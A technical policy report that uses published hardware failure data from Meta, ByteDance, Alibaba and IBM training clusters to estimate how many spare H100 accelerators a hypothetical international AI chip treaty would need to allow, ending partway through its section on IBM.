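# Hardware failure rates and spare accelerators in large AI training clusters: sizing a spares limit for an AI chip treaty

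## What a spare accelerator is and why a treaty would have to count it

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the examples here all use Nvidia's H100. Companies train their largest models on clusters of tens of thousands of these chips, and in a cluster of that size some of the hardware is always broken. Operators therefore own more chips than they use at any one moment. The others are in idle servers, away for repair, or in a storeroom.

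Researchers have proposed international agreements that would restrict AI chips, much as arms-control treaties restrict missiles. A limit on the number of chips a country may hold would need a rule for spares.

No such treaty is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither includes enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Two months later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The existing limits on AI chips are American export controls, which the Commerce Department tightened on 16 November,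 as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A plan from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei to slow AI development and a bill to ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) were both still proposals at the start of December, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and both concern American law. This report therefore describes what a chip treaty would need if governments ever wanted one.

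### How a training cluster is built

Operators mostly put hardware into service, and take it out, by the whole server. An H100 server holds eight GPUs on a tray, along with ordinary processors, memory, network equipment, a motherboard and many cables. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google's system for diagnosing broken machines, reports that each machine has over 100 parts a technician can replace. High-speed links inside the server let the GPUs exchange data much faster than a standard computer connection would (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*).

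*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster in which one layer of switches joins the GPUs in each rack of servers, a second joins the racks in an "AI zone", and a third joins the zones in a building. Further links run between buildings, because a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs does not fit into one. Messages between racks in the same zone take 7 times as long as messages within a rack, and messages between buildings take 30 times as long. Operators therefore have a reason to keep replacement servers in several places, close to the machines they may have to replace.

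The example fleet for all the calculations that follow has 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers, with every socket filled.

Training on thousands of chips is normally synchronous. Each group of chips uses its own portion of the data to calculate how the model's parameters should change. The groups then exchange these results, called gradients, add them up, apply the same change everywhere and start the next step. At Meta a normal step takes about 20 seconds. If one chip drops out, the others cannot continue without its share of the sum, and the whole job has to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026, on *AIReSim*, a simulator of cluster failures). In a single job spread over the example fleet, one failed chip would leave the other 99,999 waiting.

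Training runs are interrupted often (Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 models), and each interruption wastes more GPU time as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a restart takes up to 10 minutes with about 100,000 GPUs, and they expect a failure every 18 minutes. If a restart takes the full 10 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, go to useful work. Finding a replacement through the ordinary scheduling system could take up to 5 of those 10 minutes, so Meta can reserve a few GPUs as standbys to shorten the search.

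In a newer method, the same engineers divide the cluster into replicas of thousands of GPUs, so a failed chip stops only its own replica instead of the whole job. They report that this cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises the useful share to 80%. The cluster still needs spares, because the damaged replica needs a working server to replace the broken one, and the job runs slower until it gets one.

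### What happens to a chip that fails

One H100 in the fleet is in a server running a training job. Monitoring software then detects a fault, such as a memory error that the chip cannot correct, and the job stops. Many faults need no physical repair. Nvidia's *Break-Fix Architecture*, a reference design for companies that rent out GPU clusters, allows for resetting the GPU while its server stays in circulation, so the chip can return to service.

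If the reset does not help, the operator withdraws the whole server. Nvidia's *Runbook* for such machines calls the successive stages quarantined, draining (while work moves off the server) and remediating. CoreWeave, which rents out GPU servers, also takes a server out of production when automatic fixes fail. All eight chips go with the server, even if seven are healthy. A standby server replaces it in the job.

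The machine then goes through tests, which Wen and colleagues write take many hours. When a machine fails them, engineers still have to work out which of its hundred-odd parts is at fault. It may well be a cable. Often a technician can fix the problem by reseating a part, which means taking it out and putting it back. The tests then run again, and this cycle repeats until the machine passes or an expert takes over. Pattabiraman and colleagues distinguish automated repair, which is quick and needs no people, from manual repair, which can take days.

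Each H100 baseboard has sockets for eight GPUs. If one GPU is bad, service instructions from Lenovo, which builds H100 servers, cover replacing either that GPU with its attached heat sink or the whole baseboard. A storeroom can therefore hold loose chips, boards and complete servers, so an inspector cannot find the number of chips by counting boxes.

The manufacturer partly decides where the chip goes next. Owners of Nvidia's own H100 machine need a return number from the company before they send back a part, and they may fit only replacements that Nvidia supplies. Unless the owner already has a replacement on the shelf, the socket stays empty until Nvidia sends one. In the end, the chip or its replacement goes onto the shelf or straight into a server, or the operator scraps it.

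Pattabiraman and colleagues note that an operator can wrongly judge a server to be beyond repair and retire it, and that a server can come back from a "successful" repair still faulty. The same presumably goes for chips, so some that an operator has written off will still work, and a treaty could not rely on the operator's word for which ones.

Standby servers are confusing because people ordinarily call them spares, but their chips are already installed and connected to power and the network. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, checks each standby machine, loads its software, puts it into a low-power sleep and wakes it when another machine drops out. Pattabiraman and colleagues use "spare pool" for servers that are busy with other jobs but that the training job can take over after a delay. Those servers should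 also count as in service.

| State of the chip | Where it is | Installed? |
|---|---|---|
| In service | In a server that is running jobs | Yes |
| On standby | In an idle server, ready within minutes | Yes |
| In a withdrawn server | Still in its socket, during tests | Yes |
| In repair | Out of the server, on a bench or with the manufacturer | No |
| On the shelf | In storage, in working order | No |
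| Scrapped | Written off, though perhaps still in working order | No |

### Failure rate, time between failures and repair turnaround

The failure rate is the number of failures per server per day, or per 1,000 servers per day where the figure would otherwise be tiny. The mean time between failures is the inverse, the average running time from one failure to the next. Its meaning depends on whether it describes a single part or the whole cluster, because a cluster fails far more often than any of its parts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for clusters, estimates that if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would still have its first failure in less than half an hour. Five years is 43,800 hours, and dividing that by 100,000 links, one per GPU, gives about 0.44 hours, or 26 minutes.

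Repair turnaround is the time from removing a failed chip until it, or its replacement, is ready for use. This can be much longer than the server's downtime, because a technician can install a working spare and restart the server while the failed chip is still in transit.

Suppose a cluster has 12,500 servers with eight H100s each, and each GPU runs for an average of 96,000 hours, about eleven years, between failures. These figures are invented to give round numbers. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on restarting training jobs quickly, gives the chance that an eight-GPU server fails within H hours as 1 − e^(−8H/T), where T is the mean time between failures of one GPU. The chance of failure in one day is then about 0.2%, so about 25 servers would fail each day, or one every 58 minutes.

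Now suppose the operator has to remove the chip from its server in one failure out of five, and the repair turnaround is 30 days. The operator then removes five chips a day, so about 150 are in repair at any time. Over a year it removes 1,825 chips, an annual replacement rate of 1.8%.

The formula assumes that failures occur at random and at a steady rate. Real failures cluster, with a small proportion of servers causing most of the repeated ones, according to earlier work that Pattabiraman and colleagues cite. A real fleet would also stop more often than every 58 minutes, because cables, disks and software fail as well as chips.

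### What a limit would count

Suppose a treaty allows a country 100,000 H100s and the example fleet is all it has. If the limit covers only installed chips, the fleet fills it exactly, but chips in storage don't count, so the country may buy another 20,000 and keep them on shelves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. At that price, the extra chips would cost about $625 million, a fifth of the cost of the fleet.

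If a treaty did not count spares, a country could build up a reserve of chips without intending to. Each time a chip failed, a new one would replace it, and the old one, if repaired, would go into storage. At five failures a day, the reserve could legally grow by up to 1,825 chips a year. Stored chips cannot train a model until they are installed in servers with power and networking, so they would take longer to use than a standby server, but the treaty would not limit how many the country could hold.

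A limit that counts every chip, working or not, closes that gap. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts broken, defective or surplus chips as functional until inspectors have certified their destruction. Their draft mainly restricts training runs and monitors chips. Under a numerical ceiling, the same clause would reduce the number of chips a country could run by one for every chip in repair. With a ceiling of 100,000, 150 chips in repair and another 150 on the shelf, the country could run 99,700 chips. It would also have to give up an old chip before it took delivery of a new one.

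A loss of 0.3% is small, and if the real figures looked like these, the best treaty might simply count every chip. But at least one industry guide gives a much larger figure. *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*, written for Google Cloud by Prabhudev and Ketkar, says that companies can end up buying 10–20% more hardware than they need as a buffer against failures. Google sells an alternative to buying that hardware, and the guide gives no source for the figure, which probably includes idle servers as well as parts in storage. Still, a government that believed the figure would be unlikely to accept a rule that counted every spare, because it would expect to lose 10,000 to 20,000 working chips in the example fleet.

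The middle course is a separate spares sub-limit on chips outside servers, whether on the shelf or in repair, which together make up the non-deployed pool. Standby servers would stay under the main limit, because their chips can join a job within minutes. An operator who wanted more of them would have to run fewer chips elsewhere. The sub-limit has to be high enough to keep sockets filled while chips are away, but low enough to prevent a hidden reserve of chips that a country declares as spares but does not need for repairs and could put to work if it broke the treaty. The invented inputs above would justify a pool of a few hundred chips for the example fleet, while Google's buffer would justify up to 20,000 if all of it sat in storage. Narrowing that range requires data on how often hardware fails in real clusters.

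## What Meta's training runs reported about failures

Meta has published several sets of failure data. One covers the training of Llama 3 405B, a 405-billion-parameter language model released in July 2024. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's Llama Team (2024) counted every interruption of the training job during 54 days on 16,384 H100s.

The job stopped 466 times. Operators stopped it on purpose 47 times, for instance to upgrade firmware or change the training data, and the other 419 interruptions were unexpected. The team attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automated systems handled nearly all the restarts, so staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training.

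| Cause | Interruptions | Share as printed | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 30.1% | 35.3% |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Other server parts (seven kinds) | 21 | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| GPU on-chip memory | 19 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
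| GPU system processor | 17 | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Communication timeout, cause unknown | 7 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| GPU thermal interface and sensors | 6 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Other dependency | 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Total | 419 | 94.9% | 100% |

The "faulty GPU" row lists 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions as 30.1%, but 148 is 35.3% of 419. The count is almost certainly right, because the printed percentages add up to only 94.9% and correcting this one brings the total to 100%. The mistake also affects the team's statement that GPU problems caused 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions, which is the sum of the printed percentages in the six GPU rows. The counts in those rows add up to 268, or 64.0%.

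The 78% is harder to check. The rows that name a piece of hardware, plus the unplanned maintenance that the team also treats as suspected hardware trouble, add up to 356 interruptions, or 85%. Without the network row, the share is 77%. Meta (2025), a blog post on the reliability of the company's AI hardware, gives "over 66%" for the Llama 3 models, but for a narrower group of parts, namely GPU memory, the GPU's processing grid and network switches. Those rows come to about 65%. These differences matter little for a limit on chips, which depends on the 268 GPU events and not on broken cables.

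### From counts to rates

The 16,384 GPUs fill 2,048 servers, which over 54 days make 110,592 server-days. The 419 unexpected interruptions therefore come to 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day. In the example fleet of 12,500 servers, that rate would mean about 47 interruptions a day, or one every 30 minutes.

*Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, from the research institute Epoch AI, gets the same interval by another route. It divides the GPU-hours by the number of interruptions to get one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or one every 30 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. It counts all 419 interruptions as hardware failures, including 54 software bugs, which should not become more frequent just because an operator adds servers. If only 78% of the interruptions grow with the cluster, the interval is 39 minutes.

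The 268 GPU events in 54 days are a rate of about 1,810 a year (268 × 365 / 54), equal to 11% of the number of chips (16,384). If each event required a new chip, the example fleet would need about 11,000 replacements a year, or 30 a day. With the 30-day repair turnaround assumed earlier, about 900 chips would be in repair at any time, compared with 150 under the invented inputs.

The true figure is probably well below 11%, since many GPU faults clear with a reset. Meta (2024), in a post on training language models at scale, describes how its staff track GPUs with repeated memory errors and send them back only when the error rate passes the manufacturer's threshold. However, the Llama count covers only faults that stopped this one job, so it misses GPUs that failed tests beforehand or failed in servers doing other work.

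Chance matters less than either of these. If failures are random, a count of 268 typically varies by about 16 in either direction, which changes the 11% by less than one percentage point. It is less clear whether the 54 days were typical. Epoch AI uses the Llama data partly because it believes they describe H100s in their stable phase, after the early months when manufacturing and installation faults cause extra failures.

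The Llama 3 failure rate may be too high for a fleet that has been running for several years, because it comes from new servers. Meta (2025), in a history of its infrastructure, dates its first two large H100 clusters, with 24,000 GPUs each, to late 2023. The company trained the largest Llama 3 model on one of them and published the results in July 2024, so the servers were less than a year old. Meta's 2024 post lists two faults that are most common early in a server's life: GPUs that the server can no longer detect, and bad network cables.

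### The job with 32,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues, the Meta engineers who proposed training in separate replicas, also report on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs. It suffered 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, about 40% fewer than the Llama job, and 95–97% of its time was useful. They list 678 unexpected interruptions by cause:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% |
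| PCIe device | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication timeout | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU compute | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bug | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Kernel fault | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboot | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical error or silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switch or cable | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drive | 30 | 4.4% |
| GPU on-chip memory | 8 | 1.2% |
| All others | 12 | 1.8% |

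PCIe is the standard connection between a server's main processors and its GPUs, drives and network cards. A firmware bug in the drives caused some of the PCIe problems and the GPUs caused others, but Salpekar and colleagues do not report the share from each.

The paper reports that memory problems rose to replace faulty GPU compute as the top cause of interruptions. However, the rate of memory faults fell a little, from 3.0 events per 100 chips per year in the Llama run to 2.4, and the rate of compute faults fell from 6.1 to 0.8. Memory is now the top cause because compute faults became about eight times rarer. The rates for the newer run use an estimated length of about 72 days, because the paper does not give one. About 4,096 servers with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day would have 9.4 interruptions a day, and the run had 678.

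The GPU events (memory, compute and thermal) come to 214, or 3.3% of the chips per year. Adding every PCIe event and every case of data corruption raises the figure to 5.8%. Both percentages are calculated from the published counts and again assume a new chip for every event. For the example fleet, 3.3% would mean about 3,300 chips a year, with 270 in repair at a time if the turnaround were 30 days.

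So Meta's GPU events per chip fell to between a third and a half of the Llama level, but the number of discarded chips may not have fallen as much. Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop in compute faults to fixes for particular failures and to "the aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Removing a suspect GPU before it stops the job prevents an interruption, but the GPU still goes to repair. Better monitoring could lower the interruption rate while raising the number of chips in repair, and the paper doesn't give the number of GPUs swapped.

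#### Data corruption

Meta's engineers traced all 37 data-corruption events to seven servers, which shows how far the number of events can differ from the number of broken chips. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, and the job continues with bad numbers until something visibly goes wrong with the model. In one case, a block of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion in the model, jumped by more than ten million. The engineers identified the server that held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Such investigations took several hours to several days, during which the same servers could cause repeated events. For most other faults, automated systems removed the server quickly, so there were probably far fewer events per server.

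In its reliability post, Meta puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, without giving a time period. That rate would mean about 100 faulty chips in the example fleet. Seven servers with one bad chip each would be only one chip in about 4,700, so either the engineers missed some bad chips or the two figures measure different things.

These chips are difficult for a treaty to handle because an operator may have good reason to withdraw one, but an inspector who switched it on might find nothing wrong. They start normally and pass many tests, and whether they fail can depend on the data, the temperature and the voltage. Some fail only after months of use.

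### A failure every 18 minutes

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. That is 80 a day, or 6.4 per 1,000 servers per day, which is 2.8 times the rate of 2.3 they report for 32,000 GPUs. At the lower rate, the larger cluster would have about 29 failures a day, or one every 50 minutes.

Size alone cannot explain the gap, since a rate per server already adjusts for size. The servers in the bigger cluster, or the network around them, would have to be less reliable, which is possible. According to Meta's history of its infrastructure, the company emptied five data centres to build a cluster of 129,000 H100s in a matter of months, and a cluster that new would have many early faults. Traffic between buildings also passes through extra switches and cables. However, the 32,000-GPU job had a lower rate per server than the 16,384-GPU job, so the runs Meta has documented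 show no sign that servers become less reliable as clusters grow.

The paper contains no failure log for 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues describe the rate of one failure every 18 minutes as an estimate from their studies in the introduction, but later attribute it to production data. They ran one short test on 98,304 GPUs, and they deliberately caused the failure they describe by killing a replica of 8,192 GPUs. They assume a failure every 18 minutes when they calculate how much time their method saves.

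The 18-minute figure may come from an earlier Meta study. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) found 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day on a cluster of A100s, the Nvidia GPU generation before the H100. They projected a failure every 0.23 hours, or about 14 minutes, for a job on 131,072 GPUs. Applied to the 98,304 GPUs in the later test, their rate gives one failure every 18.0 minutes. The match could be a coincidence, since Salpekar and colleagues do not explain how they got their figure. If it is not, the figure is based on older chips in a different kind of cluster.

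With a failure every 50 minutes and a 10-minute restart, ordinary synchronous training would already do useful work 80% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues claim the same share for their new method with a failure every 18 minutes. For H100s, the rates of 2.3 and 3.8 are based on counted events, but the rate of 6.4 is not. A government negotiating a spares limit should start from the first two rates. If it used the 18-minute figure instead, it could grant nearly three times the allowance that Meta's newer data would support.

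### How much the research clusters varied

Kokolis and colleagues studied 11 months of records from two clusters, RSC-1 with about 16,000 A100s and RSC-2 with about 8,000. Researchers submitted 4 million jobs over the period, and more than 40% of those on RSC-1 used a single GPU. The study's failure rate covers only jobs on more than 128 GPUs. It counts a failure when a server went down or when a job crashed within minutes of a critical alarm from the automatic health checks. It excludes ordinary crashes in a researcher's own code, whereas the Llama figure includes software bugs.

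| Data | Chips | Per 1,000 servers per day | Interval with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100s | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| Recurring Meta job | about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 50 minutes |
| Meta's 18-minute claim | 100,000 GPUs | 6.4 | 18 minutes |
| RSC-1 | about 16,000 A100s | 6.5 | 18 minutes |
| RSC-2 | about 8,000 A100s | 2.3 | 49 minutes |

The two research clusters had the same GPUs, design and owner, but RSC-1 failed 2.8 times as often as RSC-2, and technicians swapped its GPUs about three times as often. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that RSC-1's workloads, which included language models, strained the GPUs more than RSC-2's vision research did. If they are right, two countries with identical chips could need quite different numbers of spares, depending on what they use the chips for.

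The rate also changed over time. Averaged over 30 days, it was at times about 2.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day on RSC-1, and at other times it reached about 17.5. Kokolis and colleagues explain three of the episodes behind these swings:

- In late 2023 a bug in the GPU driver caused most of the job failures, until a fix ended them.
- In spring 2024 the operators added a health check for faulty connections to the file system, which then became a leading recorded cause of failure.
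- In early summer 2024 network links failed repeatedly on a small number of servers, which pushed up the rate on both clusters.

The health-check episode is partly an effect of measurement. Kokolis and colleagues observe that a new check tends to raise the apparent failure rate because it reveals a problem that was probably already there.

A few bad servers also caused many of the job failures. The researchers identified 40 "lemon" servers that kept causing jobs to fail after passing the usual checks and repairs. The 24 on RSC-1 were 1.2% of the cluster, but 13% of its daily jobs ran on them. GPUs were the root cause in 28% of the lemons, ordinary memory modules in 21% and PCIe faults in 15%. Removing these servers cut the failure rate of jobs with 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. An operator can therefore greatly reduce job failures by replacing a small number of servers, most of which have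 working GPUs.

Meta makes a much larger claim in its infrastructure history, which says the company and its partners cut the interruption rate of its first jobs on thousands of GPUs by a factor of about 50. It gives no starting rate. If the rate had fallen to the Llama level of 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, it would have started at about 190, and a job on 4,096 GPUs would at first have stopped about every 15 minutes. That may well have happened in the early weeks of a new system, which is one more reason not to base a treaty on a country's first months with a new cluster.

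### What the swings mean for a fixed allowance

Suppose a treaty allowed the example fleet a fixed number of chips in repair, based on RSC-1's average failure rate. As before, assume that one failure in five requires a technician to remove a chip and that repairs take 30 days.

| Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Chips removed per day | Chips in repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (lowest) | 6 | 190 |
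| 6.5 (average) | 16 | 490 |
| 17.5 (highest) | 44 | 1,310 |

An allowance of 490 would be about 820 chips short in the worst month, and the operator would have to leave sockets empty. An allowance of 1,310 would cover the worst month, but in the best month the country could keep about 1,120 working chips in storage that it did not need for repairs, enough to fill 140 servers. With a million chips, the surplus would be about 11,000 chips, enough for 1,400 servers.

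This calculation probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because it assumes that chip removals rise and fall with all failures. None of the three episodes that Kokolis and colleagues explain was a surge in GPU failures. A driver bug or a failed file-system connection doesn't require a new chip, and a bad network link usually requires a new cable or network card. On average over 11 months, however, the cluster with 2.8 times the failures also had about three times the GPU swaps. The failure rate is therefore a poor guide to chip replacements over a single month but seems to be a reasonable one over a long period, although two clusters are thin evidence for that.

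If a government counted chips actually removed, it could therefore set a fixed allowance much closer to the average than the 17.5 peak suggests. Letting the allowance rise automatically with reported failures would cover bad months, but it would give operators an incentive to report more failures. They could do that without lying, by adding a health check or lowering the threshold for an alarm.

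## What ByteDance, Alibaba and other operators reported

A treaty would cover many companies besides Meta. Other operators have also published failure data, but they count different events over different periods, so a government would have to convert their figures before comparing them.

### ByteDance's count across 778,135 jobs

The largest published count comes from ByteDance. Over three months its engineers recorded the incidents in every language-model training job on the company's production platform, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* lists them by symptom:

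| Symptom | Type | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA error | Explicit | 19,968 | 36.1% |
| Staff changed code or data | Manual restart | 9,582 | 17.3% |
| Processor overload | Explicit | 6,095 | 11.0% |
| Processor out of memory | Explicit | 5,567 | 10.1% |
| Job hang | Implicit | 5,506 | 9.9% |
| Disk full | Explicit | 2,755 | 5.0% |
| Network (InfiniBand) error | Explicit | 1,599 | 2.9% |
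| File system would not mount | Explicit | 1,176 | 2.1% |
| Remote storage error | Explicit | 1,104 | 2.0% |
| Software container error | Explicit | 781 | 1.4% |
| Job slowdown | Implicit | 442 | 0.8% |
| Operating system crash | Explicit | 203 | 0.4% |
| GPU memory error | Explicit | 188 | 0.3% |
| Invalid numbers in the results | Implicit | 148 | 0.3% |
| External service error | Explicit | 128 | 0.2% |
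| GPU unavailable | Explicit | 76 | 0.1% |
| Disk fault | Explicit | 47 | 0.1% |
| Total | | 55,365 | 100% |

Explicit failures produce a clear error message, and implicit ones do not. The explicit rows add up to 39,687, but elsewhere the engineers write that their recovery system, ByteRobust, identified 38,236. The difference may be failures that the system missed.

These 38,236 explicit failures are spread over 778,135 jobs, about one for every 20 jobs. This is easy to miss because the same paper also describes a single job that ran for three months on 9,600 GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026), a paper on network faults, quotes the 38,236 failures next to Meta's 419 interruptions and leaves out the number of jobs. If all 38,236 had happened in the 9,600-GPU job, its 1,200 servers would have had about 350 failures per 1,000 servers per day, nearly a hundred times the rate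 in Meta's Llama run.

The table doesn't give the number of machines, so it can't be converted into a failure rate per server. It also doesn't clearly show how many chips broke. GPU memory errors and unavailable GPUs make up 264 incidents, less than 0.5% of the total, but faulty chips probably also caused some of the errors in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs. Bugs in users' programs can cause CUDA errors too. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, ByteDance investigated 62 cases in which a program tried to use GPU memory it wasn't allowed to access. User code caused 41 of them, and the hardware or the software beneath the program caused 21.

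Another ByteDance system, Minder, which detects faulty machines in clusters of about 1,500 servers, has a very different breakdown of failures. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a South Korean company's study of a smaller cluster, cites Minder's breakdown, in which hardware inside the server caused 56% of failures, software on the server 28%, and unreachable machines 6%. GPU memory errors alone caused 39%, compared with 0.3% in the platform table. Both figures could be right, because Minder's categories cover faults in machines, whereas most of the platform's incidents are events such as full disks, overloaded processors and engineers changing their code.

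### Two ByteDance jobs on 9,600 GPUs

The same ByteDance paper has better data for a spares limit. The company trained two models on 9,600 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. One job lasted about three months. The other lasted about one month and trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text.

| How ByteDance resolved the incident | Three-month job | One-month job |
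|---|---|---|
| Withdrew machines after a clear error | 128 | 71 |
| Withdrew machines after analysing a hang or slowdown | 15 | 9 |
| Went back to an earlier version of the code | 12 | 14 |
| Restarted to change code or data | 20 | 31 |
| Total | 175 | 125 |

ByteDance therefore withdrew machines to resolve 143 incidents in the first job and 80 in the second. With 1,200 servers, this comes to about 1.3 incidents per 1,000 servers per day in the first job and 2.2 in the second.

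Meta's Llama run had a rate of 3.8, but that includes software bugs and faults that disappeared after a restart. Counting code rollbacks raises ByteDance's rates to 1.4 and 2.6. The table has no row for faults fixed by a plain restart, which were 23% of failures across 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs. If they were the same share of failures in the two jobs, the rates would be about 1.9 and 3.4, close to Meta's 2.3 and 3.8.

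The one-month job lost machines 1.7 times as fast as the three-month job, too big a gap to be chance with this many incidents. ByteDance's engineers blame the one-month job's extra downtime on its many custom optimisations, but that explains code failures better than hardware failures. They also say the cluster became more fragile as training went on. As with Meta's two research clusters, similar hardware had quite different failure rates when it did different work.

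#### Healthy machines withdrawn with the faulty ones

A single incident can take more machines out of service than are faulty. ByteDance used an earlier system, MegaScale, for a job on 12,288 GPUs. It could detect a stalled job from a drop in network traffic, but staff still had to find the faulty machine by hand. ByteRobust saves that time by withdrawing the whole group of machines in which the problem seems to lie. In a job with 9,600 GPUs, a group has about eight machines, of which usually only one or two are faulty.

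In one case, a job hung while the engineers were evaluating the model, and the system removed six servers. Several days of tests found faulty GPU cores in two of them. The other four, with 32 working GPUs, had been out of the job for days.

If ByteDance withdrew one machine for each clear error in the three-month job and eight for each analysed hang or slowdown, it would have withdrawn about 250 machines, roughly 90 to 105 of them healthy. That is 2.3 withdrawals per 1,000 machines per day, compared with 1.3 incidents. At that rate, operators of the example fleet would withdraw about 29 servers a day, containing 230 chips. These chips stay in their sockets during the tests, so they would count towards the main limit.

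ByteDance has also counted faulty chips directly, but only for silent data corruption. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* covers 35 million GPU-hours, or about 4,000 GPUs running for a year, in which ByteDance found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. That is about one faulty GPU a year for every 300, or 325 a year in the example fleet. Meta's figure of one fault per thousand devices would be consistent with this if it covered about four months.

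### Alibaba

Alibaba's published failure rates are much higher. *Unicron* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that a typical set of 128 GPUs on the company's cloud fails one to seven times a week. With eight GPUs to a server, this is 9 to 63 failures per 1,000 servers per day. The example fleet would have 110 to 780 failures a day, compared with 47 at the Llama rate.

Most of these failures probably involve no broken hardware. He et al. report that 73% of errors are transient, so a restart fixes them, and that 37% are hardware faults for which staff have to take a server out of use. These shares add up to 110%, so either some faults are counted in both groups or one of the numbers is wrong (27% would fit). With a hardware share of 27–37%, the low end of Alibaba's range falls to 2.4–3.3 hardware failures per 1,000 servers per day, about the same as Meta's and ByteDance's rates. The high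 end would still be 17–23.

He and colleagues also found that 43.4% of the most resource-intensive jobs (the top 5%) ended abnormally. That share depends on how large the jobs were and how long they ran. At Meta's Llama interruption rate, a job on only 16 servers would have a 43% chance of at least one interruption within nine and a half days, so the figure is compatible with hardware as reliable as Meta's.

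Alibaba's later papers are mostly about finding faults faster. In a 256-GPU example from He and colleagues, recovery from a fault that needed only a restart took 68 minutes, including 30 in which the job hung until a timeout expired. *Evolution of Aegis* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Alibaba built to diagnose faults. According to notes on the paper by the blogger wuql20, the system cut restarts by 84% and the time that machines sat idle during diagnosis by more than 97%. If so, restarts fell without any GPU becoming more reliable, presumably because jobs no longer restarted on the same bad machine. A treaty allowance based on restarts would have cut Alibaba's spares just as sharply, even though the company might still need to replace as many chips as before.

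*EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied performance problems in Alibaba jobs over nine months on 100,000 GPUs. It traced 11.1% of the problems to GPUs, 14.8% to the network and 18.5% to other hardware. These percentages match 3, 4 and 5 out of 27, so the data may cover as few as 27 cases. If so, three GPU problems in a fleet this large are very weak evidence of how often GPUs slow a job down.

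#### Network links

Alibaba has also published failure rates for its network, HPN. Borrill quotes monthly rates of 0.057% for the links between servers and switches and 0.051% for the switches. With one link per GPU, the example fleet would lose 57 links a month, or 0.15 per 1,000 servers per day. On the same measure, Meta's network faults came to 0.32 in the Llama run and 0.12 in the 32,000-GPU job, so the two companies' rates are roughly similar. Fewer switches fail than links, because a cluster has far fewer of them, but one failed switch can cut off many servers. ByteDance assumes in its tests that a switch failure removes 32 machines at once.

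Reported link failure rates depend heavily on whether the operator counts flaps, which are brief dropouts from which the link recovers. An industry slide reproduced by Borrill, who could not confirm who made it, assumes that an optical link flaps about 33 times as often as it fails permanently. Two operators with identical cables could therefore report link failure rates that differ by a factor of about 33, though neither rate matters much for a limit on chips.

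### IBM, vivo, Huawei and Google

IBM's rate is among the lowest. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) covers two years on Vela, a cluster with thousands of GPUs. On average about 2% of its servers crashed each month (0.7 per 1,000 servers per day), and 5% crashed in the worst month (1.7 per 1,000 per day). A main cause was failure of the baseboard that holds the GPUs, which the vendor usually had to fix or replace. Failed memory modules were quicker to fix because IBM's own staff could replace them.

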